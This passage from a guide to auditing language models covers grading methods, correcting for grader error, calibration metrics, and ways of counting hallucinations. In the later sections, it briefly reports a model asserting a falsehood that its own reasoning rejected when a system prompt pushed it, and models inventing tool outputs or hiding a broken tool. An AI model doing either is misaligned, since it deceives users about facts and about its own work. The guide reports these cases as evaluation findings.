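which here is 5.1 points. The likely range is therefore about 1 to 11 points in A's favour. McNemar's test, the exact version of the method used earlier to compare hosts, gives a similar answer: equally good models would produce a split as uneven as 20 to 8 less than 4% of the time.

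Unpaired intervals are often too wide to separate good models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3 technical report gave unpaired intervals of around 7 points for one set of results. By that method, two models would have to differ by about 10 points to be distinguishable, and many of the models in the report differed by less.

An auditor who makes many comparisons will also find some differences by chance. Twenty comparisons between identical systems will produce, on average, one that looks significant at the 95% level. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After correcting for all 36 possible pairs, Chandrahas found that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. The auditor can limit the problem by naming, before the run, the few comparisons that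 matter.

### Four ways to grade

An audit needs at least five labels for a model's responses: correct, incorrect, abstained, refused and unreadable. A capability test needs only the first two. The auditor can assign the five labels in four ways.

| Method | Best suited to | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Multiple choice, numbers, required formats | Marks "Paris, France" wrong because the key has "Paris" |
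| Keyword rules | Refusal codes and fixed phrases | Takes "You cannot safely mix these cleaners" for a refusal |
| Model grader | Long answers and varied wording | Flags a true detail because the key omits it |
| Human graders | Disputed answers, and checks on the other methods | Miss errors outside their own field |

A rigid grading rule can make a model seem more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 prompt wordings. On a set of science questions, a rule that compared the probabilities of the answer options gave Gemma-2 accuracies from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model compared the replies with the correct answer, the standard deviation was half a point. A model grader isn't always necessary, though. For mathematics problems, a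 program that recognised equivalent expressions gave about equally stable results.

Human graders in the same study confirmed that for most questions (73%), the answers to all 12 wordings got the same grade. For the other 27%, the grade varied with the wording. The overall score can therefore stay the same while a fair number of individual answers change, which matters to a pupil who receives one of those answers.

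One difficulty with model graders is deciding what counts as an error. Suppose a model is asked when Tower Bridge opened, and the answer key gives 1894. The model replies that the Prince of Wales opened it in 1894, which is true. A grader that looks for support in the key will mark the detail about the Prince as made up, while a grader that looks for false statements will accept the answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared word-overlap rules and seven model graders with human labels on 900 answers. Two people working separately agreed well, scoring 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the automatic methods agreed substantially less well with the human labels. Most of the model graders improved when they were told to look for false statements rather than for anything missing from the key.

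Rewording the grader's instructions can also change its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two small OpenAI models the same grading task in two equivalent wordings, and the preferred answer changed on 2 of 10 questions for one model and 3 of 10 for the other. Ten questions are too few to give a reliable rate, but these changes are reason enough to test any grader with a second wording, as *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends.

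A model grader may give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four model graders repeatedly check the output of two simulated human-resources tools. Their yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but the reasons they gave varied widely. On tasks such as counting words, as few as 19% of runs gave the most common reason, because the graders reported different counts. Ordinary code can count words perfectly, so Shergadwala recommends using code for all such checks and model graders only for judgements that depend on meaning.

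### When the grader fails instead of the model

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) shows most clearly how much grading can matter. It audits 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using the same 500 items from each benchmark for every model and five versions of each prompt. Its most detailed results cover five instruction-trained models from different developers.

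One prompt for ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, told the models to think step by step and put the letter of their answer on the last line. The scoring program looked for a letter at the very start of the reply or alone on a line. Most replies began with a word such as "Let" or "Looking" and gave the letter inside a sentence, so the program marked them wrong. The five models averaged between 71% and 90% under the other four prompts, but their measured accuracy under this one was between 10% and 20%, a relative drop of 72–88% and below the 25% expected from random guessing.

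Karmakar and Chatterjee had saved every reply, so they could test whether the models or the program had failed. They first ran a new program that searched the saved replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is". This recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy on average, but only 76% for Qwen-2.5-7B, because some of its replies repeated a letter over and over or ran out of space. They then added "Final answer:" to the end of each saved reply and had the model produce a single letter. This recovered 102.7% of the lost accuracy, so the models did slightly better than under the other prompts.

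The study also found a less obvious problem in how calibration is measured. A common summary is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The study based the model's confidence in each answer on the probability it assigned to that answer's letter as the first thing it would write. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 30%, the other letters 10% between them, and words such as "The" the remaining 60%. Its raw confidence in B is 30%, but counting only the valid letters, it is 30/40, or 75%. Researchers report results from both methods as ECE, yet across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, the two differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the same model looked very poorly calibrated by one method, with an ECE of 0.891, and well calibrated by the other, with an ECE of 0.066.

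The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, but sometimes got no number. Mistral-7B gave a readable figure for only 0.2% of its answers about the sentiment of film reviews under one prompt, and for 98.8% under another. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the lower figure to 32%. Averaging over the prompts would have made an almost total failure under one wording look like a moderate problem with the model. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore report the share of readable replies for each combination and exclude any combination below 80% from their averages. On a hard ten-option test, the confidence that the models did state was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

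Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to rewording. On the film reviews, accuracy varied between prompts by 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and by 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is almost twice the size. Some of this variation may also come from the scoring rule, given what Hua and colleagues found.

All of these models are small, and the tests used English classification and multiple-choice questions, so an auditor of a leading commercial system shouldn't expect the same numbers. But the scoring mistake could happen with any model. For example, a script that recorded Claude Fable 5's blank refusals as wrong answers would make a similar mistake. To catch such mistakes, an auditor can read 50 or so replies beside their grades before the main run, publish the exact scoring rule, and keep the full replies so that others can grade them again.

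### Correcting a rate for grader error

Even a good grader makes mistakes, and they don't usually cancel out. The auditor can measure them by having people label a sample of the same answers. Let *s* be the share of true failures that the grader catches and *c* the share of good answers that it clears. If the true failure rate is *θ*, the grader will flag a share

*f* = *sθ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *θ*).

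The first part is real failures and the second is false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

*θ* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to model graders. Suppose a grader flags 12% of the homework service's answers, catches 85% of true failures and clears 95% of good answers. The true rate is then

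(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%.

Out of 1,000 answers, about 88 are failures, and the grader catches 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the roughly 912 good answers, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false alarms.

If the same grader flags only 5% of answers, the estimate is zero, because it wrongly flags 5% of good answers and would flag that many even if every answer were good. If it flags 4%, the formula gives a negative number, which the auditor reports as zero. Neither result proves that the system never fails.

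The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because *s* and *c* are themselves estimates. Its approximate margin is

1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀) / (*s* + *c* − 1),

where people have labelled *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ good answers. With 600 graded answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the 8.75% estimate has a margin of 5.9 points. With 20 failures and 180 good answers, the margin falls to 5.2 points for the same amount of human work. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms, so it helps to check more good answers. With this second set of labels, a system with 5% of its answers flagged could still have a true failure rate of about 4.5%. Lee and colleagues add a small adjustment that makes the interval more accurate for small samples.

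A random sample of 200 answers would contain roughly that mixture of failures and good answers. The auditor shouldn't calculate *s* and *c* directly from 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers, because that sample would contain too few of the failures the grader missed, which would make the grader seem to catch more than it does. The labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdicts.

Because human labels are expensive, an auditor may want to measure the grader's errors on one model and apply the correction to another. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which they also depended on which model had written the answer. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the grader,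 Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of labels increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval far from zero.

The cause was the formula's denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error about elevenfold. Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the formula then gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to refine the estimate they give, relying on it less when the grader is poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

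An auditor comparing two models should therefore have people label answers from both and publish *s*, *c* and the number of labels for each. If *s* + *c* − 1 is close to zero for either model, no formula can make the grader's verdicts usable, and the auditor will have to improve the grader or use human grades for a smaller sample.

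## Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

Once every answer is graded, the auditor of the homework service can check whether the model's confidence was too high overall, and whether it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Both checks require a number for the model's confidence in each answer. Few chatbots display one, and different methods of obtaining it can give quite different numbers for the same answer.

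### Three ways to obtain a confidence value

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers usually calculate token confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, as in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Just multiplying the probabilities would give long answers low confidence because of their length. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, the product is 36%, and the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.36, or 71%.

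Token confidence is available only if the auditor runs the model or the host provides the token probabilities. *Safety-Flag*, Hu's test of models as content moderators, could obtain them for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini but not for the newer GPT-5.4 mini, whose API does not return them. Token confidence also depends on wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that date the Battle of Hastings to 1066, but split it between "1066" and "In 1066", so that neither gets a high value.

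An auditor can measure stated confidence without special access by asking the model how likely its answer is to be right. But the model generates this number like any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities. The number can also change with the wording of the request or the scale, and Karmakar and Chatterjee found that some models often leave it out.

The auditor can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the settings, and see how often the answers agree. If 7 of 10 replies give the same date, the confidence in that date is 70%. This too works with any chatbot, but it takes ten queries per question instead of one, and someone has to decide which differently worded replies count as the same answer. The method fails when the model repeats a misconception every time, because the wrong answer then gets a confidence of 100%.

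*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Users rely on what the model tells them, including hedges such as "I think". Token probabilities are more useful to a developer building a system that withholds doubtful answers. Stated confidence is the natural choice for the homework service, perhaps with repeated answers on a sample of questions.

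The auditor also has to decide when to ask the model for its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that a number given before the model starts reasoning estimates its chance of solving the question, whereas a number given afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. Reported confidence can change a lot during a long task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents reported their confidence with every action, and it averaged 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while their actual success rate was 31%.

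Pupils don't normally ask for a probability, and adding that request to a question may change the answer. The auditor can avoid this by sending the question as a pupil would and asking for the confidence in a second message. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, set out a rule that applies to all three methods: the confidence and the grade must belong to the same answer. An auditor who grades the most common of ten replies is testing something other than the single reply a pupil gets.

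### A worked example

Suppose the model answers 100 questions and states one of three levels of confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| All | 100 | 63 | 63% | 20.5 points |

A reliability diagram plots these groups with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. All three points here lie below it, so the model is overconfident, most of all when its confidence is highest. The diagram should also show how uncertain each point is. By Wilson's method, the true accuracy of the 60% group could be from 30% to 70%, so that group might be well calibrated. The range for the 95% group is 56% to 81%, which rules out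 good calibration.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*conf*ₖ − *acc*ₖ|,

where group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* answers. Here it is

0.50 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.205.

The Brier score needs no groups. For each answer, it takes the confidence *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences:

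Brier = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

A right answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The three groups add 13.625, 8.4 and 5.2, for a total of 27.225 and a Brier score of about 0.272, where lower is better. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and the 15 wrong answers at 95% account for about half the total. A model that gave no information, by saying 50% every time, would score 0.25, which is better than this model's score.

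AUROC ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (*H* + *T*/2) / (*R* × *W*),

where *R* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong answers, *H* is the number of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, and *T* is the number of ties. With 63 right answers and 37 wrong ones, there are 2,331 pairs. The 35 right answers at 95% beat the 22 wrong answers at lower levels, which makes 770 pairs, and the 18 right answers at 80% beat the 10 wrong ones at 60%, which makes 180 more. Another 841 pairs are ties. AUROC is therefore (950 + 420.5) / 2,331, or about 0.59, not much better than the 0.5 of guessing.

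### Why one measure is not enough

The table compares this model with three imaginary ones that also get 63 of the 100 questions right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.205 | 0.272 | 0.59 |
| Always 63% | 0 | 0.233 | 0.50 |
| Always 99% | 0.36 | 0.363 | 0.50 |
| 99% when right, 98% when wrong | 0.36 | 0.355 | 1.00 |

The model whose confidence is always 63% has perfect calibration and the best Brier score, but its confidence doesn't help a pupil decide which answers to check. Although the model in the last row scores very badly on two of the measures, anyone who noticed the pattern could use its confidence to catch every mistake.

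For a model that always reports 99% confidence, ECE is 99% minus its accuracy. It would fall from 0.36 to 0.02 on questions easy enough for the model to get 97% of them right, although the model would be no better at judging its own answers. Something similar can happen with real models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several leading models an easy quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy was 97.1%, which looks like almost perfect calibration. On a harder test in the same study, which involved finding facts in financial documents, its accuracy was 82.9%. If its confidence had stayed the same, the gap would have grown from 0.8 points to 15.

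ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On the chart quiz, Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, with 97.8% confidence and 84.3% accuracy. Underconfidence leads users to waste time checking correct answers, and overconfidence leads them to miss mistakes, so an auditor should publish average confidence and accuracy beside the ECE. Reporting results separately for different kinds of items also helps. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B had an overall ECE of 0.368, but its ECE was 0.030 on harmful content and 0.730 on harmless content, most of which it wrongly flagged.

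A Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, so it means little without a baseline. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares its 15 models with a guesser who is right a quarter of the time and always states 25% confidence, which gives a score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. A human tester with 70.5% accuracy scored 0.105, level with the best two models.

A leading model can be poorly calibrated and still usefully rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) covers 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 of them, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. Its probabilities still ranked the conjectures usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 6 of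 the 26 conjectures to which it had given at least 70%, compared with 3 of the other 61. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with those 26, but shouldn't expect the model to solve most of them.

### Groups and sample size

The worked example has only three levels of confidence, so the groups are obvious. When a model gives many different confidence values, the auditor has to divide them into bins, often ten of equal width, and the choice of bins can change the ECE. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 81% confidence and gets them all right, then gives 50 at 89% and gets 35 right. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is zero. If the bins are 5 points wide, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a 19-point gap between confidence and accuracy, and ECE is 0.19.

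Narrow bins have a different drawback. Chance moves the accuracy of every group a little, and ECE counts each gap as positive, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a score above zero. In a group of *n* answers with true accuracy *p*, the average gap due to chance is about

0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a perfectly calibrated model's answers were spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 100%, its ECE would average about 0.10 with 100 answers and 0.03 with 1,000. A published ECE of 0.08 from a small test may therefore be due to chance alone. To check, an auditor can simulate a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence values by marking each answer right or wrong at random, with the stated confidence as the probability of being right. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the ECEs that chance would produce. In the worked example, they would average about 0.05, so its measured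 ECE of 0.205 is clear evidence of miscalibration.

It is best to fix the bins before the run and report a second method as a check, such as bins that each hold the same number of answers. The choice of method often matters less than the example suggests. When Kim and Kang compared stated with token confidence, switching between four ways of estimating calibration error changed the difference by only 0.005 to 0.027. Hu found that equal-sized bins ranked the models in the same order, and that about 150 items from each of seven benchmarks gave nearly the same ranking as the full set. The choice of what to count as confidence, which Karmakar and Chatterjee examined, can matter much more.

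### Correcting the confidence afterwards

If a model is overconfident in a regular way, a developer can correct its numbers without retraining it. In the worked example, the simplest correction would replace 95% with 70%, 80% with 60%, and 60% with 50%. A common alternative, temperature scaling, needs only one adjustable number, *T*:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*T*)).

A *T* above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. With *T* = 3.5, the model's 95%, 80% and 60% become about 70%, 60% and 53%, and ECE falls from 0.205 to 0.007. (This *T* is separate from the temperature setting that controls a model's randomness.)

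The developer has to choose *T* on one set of answers and test it on another, because a correction looks better than it is on the answers used to fit it. Hu did this for six general-purpose open models, all of them overconfident, choosing each model's *T* on half the items and testing it on the other half. ECE fell to between about a sixth and a third of its original value.

Temperature scaling did not and could not change AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. The corrected confidence scores match accuracy better overall, but they are no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. The correction also helps users only if they see the corrected numbers. If the homework service shows pupils the model's original 95%, the audit should report the original ECE.

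Corrections can fail when the questions change. Suppose the homework service chooses its *T* in the autumn, and pupils send harder questions in exam season. Only 45% of the answers that the model gives at 95% confidence are now right, so the corrected figure of 70% is still 25 points too high. If the questions became easier instead, the corrected figure would be too low. One value of *T* may not suit both easy and hard questions, since *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones.

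Training a model to state better confidence has the same weakness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests such training on questions like those in the training data and on unfamiliar ones. In one version of the test, the model answered each question several times, and its confidence was the average it stated in the replies that gave the most common answer. Training cut ECE from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar questions and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones. The trained model was still slightly worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than the untrained model had been on familiar ones. An auditor should check any correction on a fresh sample of users' questions.

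### Results on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam provides the longest public series of calibration results for leading models. Each model answers 2,500 very hard questions and gives its confidence in each answer. The published figure is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Squaring makes large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. In the worked example, the RMS error would be 21%, compared with an ECE of 20.5%.

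Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the models had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80% when the test came out in early 2025. The table shows later results from its leaderboard, with model names from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Mistral Medium 3 and GLM 4.5 date from 2025 and the others from 2026. The last column shows the calculated calibration error each model would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence every time.

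| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% | 95% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

Calibration error has fallen considerably, but much of the fall comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error was barely lower than it would have been if the model had claimed certainty every time. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate but much better calibrated. The gap is wider still between Gemini and the model ranked just above it on the leaderboard, which has almost the same accuracy (46.5%) but a calibration error of only 20%. Good calibration is therefore possible on these questions,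 though some developers have come closer to it than others. Calibration figures are missing for some newer models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, for which Scale Labs lists only an accuracy of 46.1%.

These numbers probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use. The organisers accepted questions only if several leading models of the time had failed on them, so the test contains many questions on which models are more confident than they should be. Errors in the answer key also make models look more overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If a model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, but one in ten of the listed answers is wrong, its measured accuracy will be about 81%, and it will seem overconfident by 9 points. The organisers have since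 removed or corrected many questions in a version called HLE-Rolling.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination, as some readers do, because it measures only how well a model estimates its accuracy after answering. A model could be perfectly calibrated and still give the user an invented answer to which it had assigned 5% confidence.

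### Whether reasoning helps

Studies of reasoning and stated confidence seem to disagree. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length state better-calibrated confidence than ordinary models, and that their estimates improve as the reasoning goes on. By removing parts of the written reasoning, the researchers found that the benefit came largely from considering alternatives and revisiting earlier steps. Ordinary models improved similarly when the prompt contained examples of this slower style.

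*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that giving reasoning models a larger thinking budget made them more overconfident. But the models were judging how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, rather than judging their own answers. The paper also compared longer with shorter reasoning, whereas the other study compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. Some reasoning may well improve calibration, even if adding much more may not. Looking up evidence helped far more in this test. A system with search chose the experts' confidence level correctly 89.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for reasoning models.

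More recent models are better calibrated on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on telling real portraits from artificial ones. Most models in the June 2026 group were overconfident, by as much as 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick. In the July group, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The July models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, though average confidence on right and wrong answers still differed by at most 12.4 points. The study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the newer models differ in many other ways.

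If users can choose the reasoning level, the auditor should measure calibration at two or more levels, because a result from one may not hold at another.

### Stated confidence against token confidence

Studies that compare stated confidence with token confidence also reach different conclusions, and Kim and Kang show that one reason is the text placed before an answer when its token probabilities are read. They took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only this text, keeping the answers, grades and stated confidence fixed. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token confidence averaged 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it.

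Average token confidence changed even more, from 15% to 73%. The signal with the lower ECE switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Four larger models, up to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, showed the same sensitivity. Since users' answers come from one particular prompt, an auditor should read the token probabilities after that prompt and publish the prompt.

Whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated also depends on the task. On average, Kim and Kang's models had a higher ECE for stated confidence (0.433) than for token confidence (about 0.31), but in Hu's test stated confidence was better calibrated for every model. Hu's models only had to choose between flagging a post and leaving it alone, so the probability could not be split among different wordings of the same answer.

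Token confidence has an advantage over stated confidence when a system can tolerate very few false alarms, because it takes many more values than a round number from 0 to 100. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models as detectors of unsafe or hallucinated text and allowed false alarms on only 1% of the good items. With stated confidence, the models caught 10% of the bad items without reasoning and 15.5% with it, which was worse than with token confidence.

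An auditor can combine stated confidence with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* asks the model to write its confidence as a decimal, then reads the probability of every digit that could follow "0.", not just the one the model chooses. If the model gives a 60% probability to "9" and 40% to "7", the method uses the midpoint of each digit's range and calculates 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. This gives a finer scale but requires token probabilities, so an auditor of a closed reasoning model that doesn't expose them has to rely on stated confidence and repeated answers.

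## Measuring invented answers

A pupil who copies an invented date into an essay loses the same mark whether the model was 60% or 95% confident in it. An audit therefore counts invented answers as well as checking the model's confidence. Results are hard to compare between tests because testers disagree about what counts as an invention and what to divide the total by.

### False claims and unsupported claims

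Suppose a pupil pastes a passage about the Great Fire of London into the homework service and asks for a summary. The passage misprints the year as 1665 instead of 1666 and doesn't mention where the fire began.

| Statement in the summary | True? | Supported by the passage? |
|---|---|---|
| The fire happened in 1665. | No | Yes |
| The fire began in Pudding Lane. | Yes | No |
| The fire began in a brewery. | No | No |

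A grader who checks facts will reject the first and third statements, while a grader who checks fidelity to the passage will reject the second and third. The right check depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract needs to know what the contract contains, so an added clause is an error even if such clauses are common. Someone who asks a history question only needs a true answer. When users supply documents, the auditor can record whether each claim is true and whether the documents support it.

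Fidelity tests measure instruction following as well as invention. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluHard* that a model may add outside facts because it is bad at following the instruction to use only the document. An auditor should therefore give that instruction explicitly and publish its wording.

Anthropic has a separate category, situational hallucinations, for errors about the model's own circumstances, such as describing an attachment that the user never sent. In one of its tests, 500 prompts ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tool for doing so. A response fails if it leads the user to believe that a tool ran and makes up the output. In a similar OpenAI test, a task needs web search but the search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. These errors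 matter for the homework service because a pupil has more reason to trust an answer presented as coming from a search.

Models sometimes make false statements because of their instructions. The MASK test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it otherwise gives, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that the model would write that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt pushed it to, even though it identified the claim as false in its reasoning. An auditor who finds a strange falsehood in a product should check the system prompt before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

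### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose two models are asked the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and 300 wrong and declines 100. Model B gets 400 right and 100 wrong and declines 500. Testers could publish any of three figures as the "hallucination rate".

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 300/1,000 = 30% | 100/1,000 = 10% | How often a question leads to a wrong answer |
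| Attempted answers | 300/900 = 33% | 100/500 = 20% | How often an answer on the screen is wrong |
| Questions not answered correctly | 300/400 = 75% | 100/600 = 17% | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

Model B does better on all three rates, but its advantage ranges from less than twofold to more than fourfold. The first rate suits a manager who wants to know how many mistakes to expect, and the second suits a pupil looking at an answer. The third describes the model's tendency to guess, and it can get worse even when the model improves. If model A learned the answers to 90 of the 100 questions it had declined, it would still give 300 wrong answers, but the third rate would rise from 75% to 97% (300 of 310).

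The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. On *AA-Omniscience*, the test of factual recall described earlier, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 got 46.9% of questions right and 26.5% wrong and declined 26.6%. Claude Mythos 5 got 20.9% wrong and declined 5.7%, which leaves 73.4% right. Mythos 5's wrong answers were a smaller share of all questions (20.9% against 26.5%) and of attempts (22% against 36%), but a much larger share of questions not answered correctly (79% against 50%). Anthropic regards the share of all questions as the most direct measure of factual hallucination, whereas Artificial Analysis, which created the test, publishes the share of questions not answered correctly, so the two organisations could disagree about which model hallucinates more based on the same answers.

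Testers also count different units, such as claims or whole responses. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an essay with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% chance of containing at least one error. In practice, errors tend to occur together, which lowers the second figure, but a long response still has more chances to fail. A figure such as GPT-6 Astra's 4.2%, which OpenAI changed twice in two days, is hard to interpret until the reader knows what OpenAI counted and what it divided by.

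### Recall without tools

*AA-Omniscience* tests what a model can recall without search, documents or other help. Jackson and colleagues built the original questions with an automated agent that took facts from authoritative sources in 42 topics, including law, health and software. The agent removed or rewrote ambiguous questions and kept those hard enough for leading models. Each question has one short answer. The researchers tell the model in the prompt that declining is better than answering wrongly.

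A model grader then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main scores are

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

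hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

Partly correct answers add nothing to the net score, but they lower the hallucination rate because they appear only in its denominator. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, a penalty that won't suit every service. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of 36 when the test came out. Such a model was unlikely, since all those tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

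In version 1.1, the October 2026 revision, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54). Artificial Analysis gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and declined or partly answered the other 37% or so. Per 100 questions, it would give about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones.

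Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so its score is at most 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Its low hallucination rate therefore comes with many questions left unanswered or only partly answered. A hospital pharmacist might accept that, but someone preparing for a quiz probably wouldn't.

Fable 5.1's score comes from a configuration with fallback switched on, so another model may have written some of the answers. Removing easy questions lowered most models' net scores, so a lower score than on the test's earlier version doesn't mean a model got worse. The test shows little sign of contamination. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

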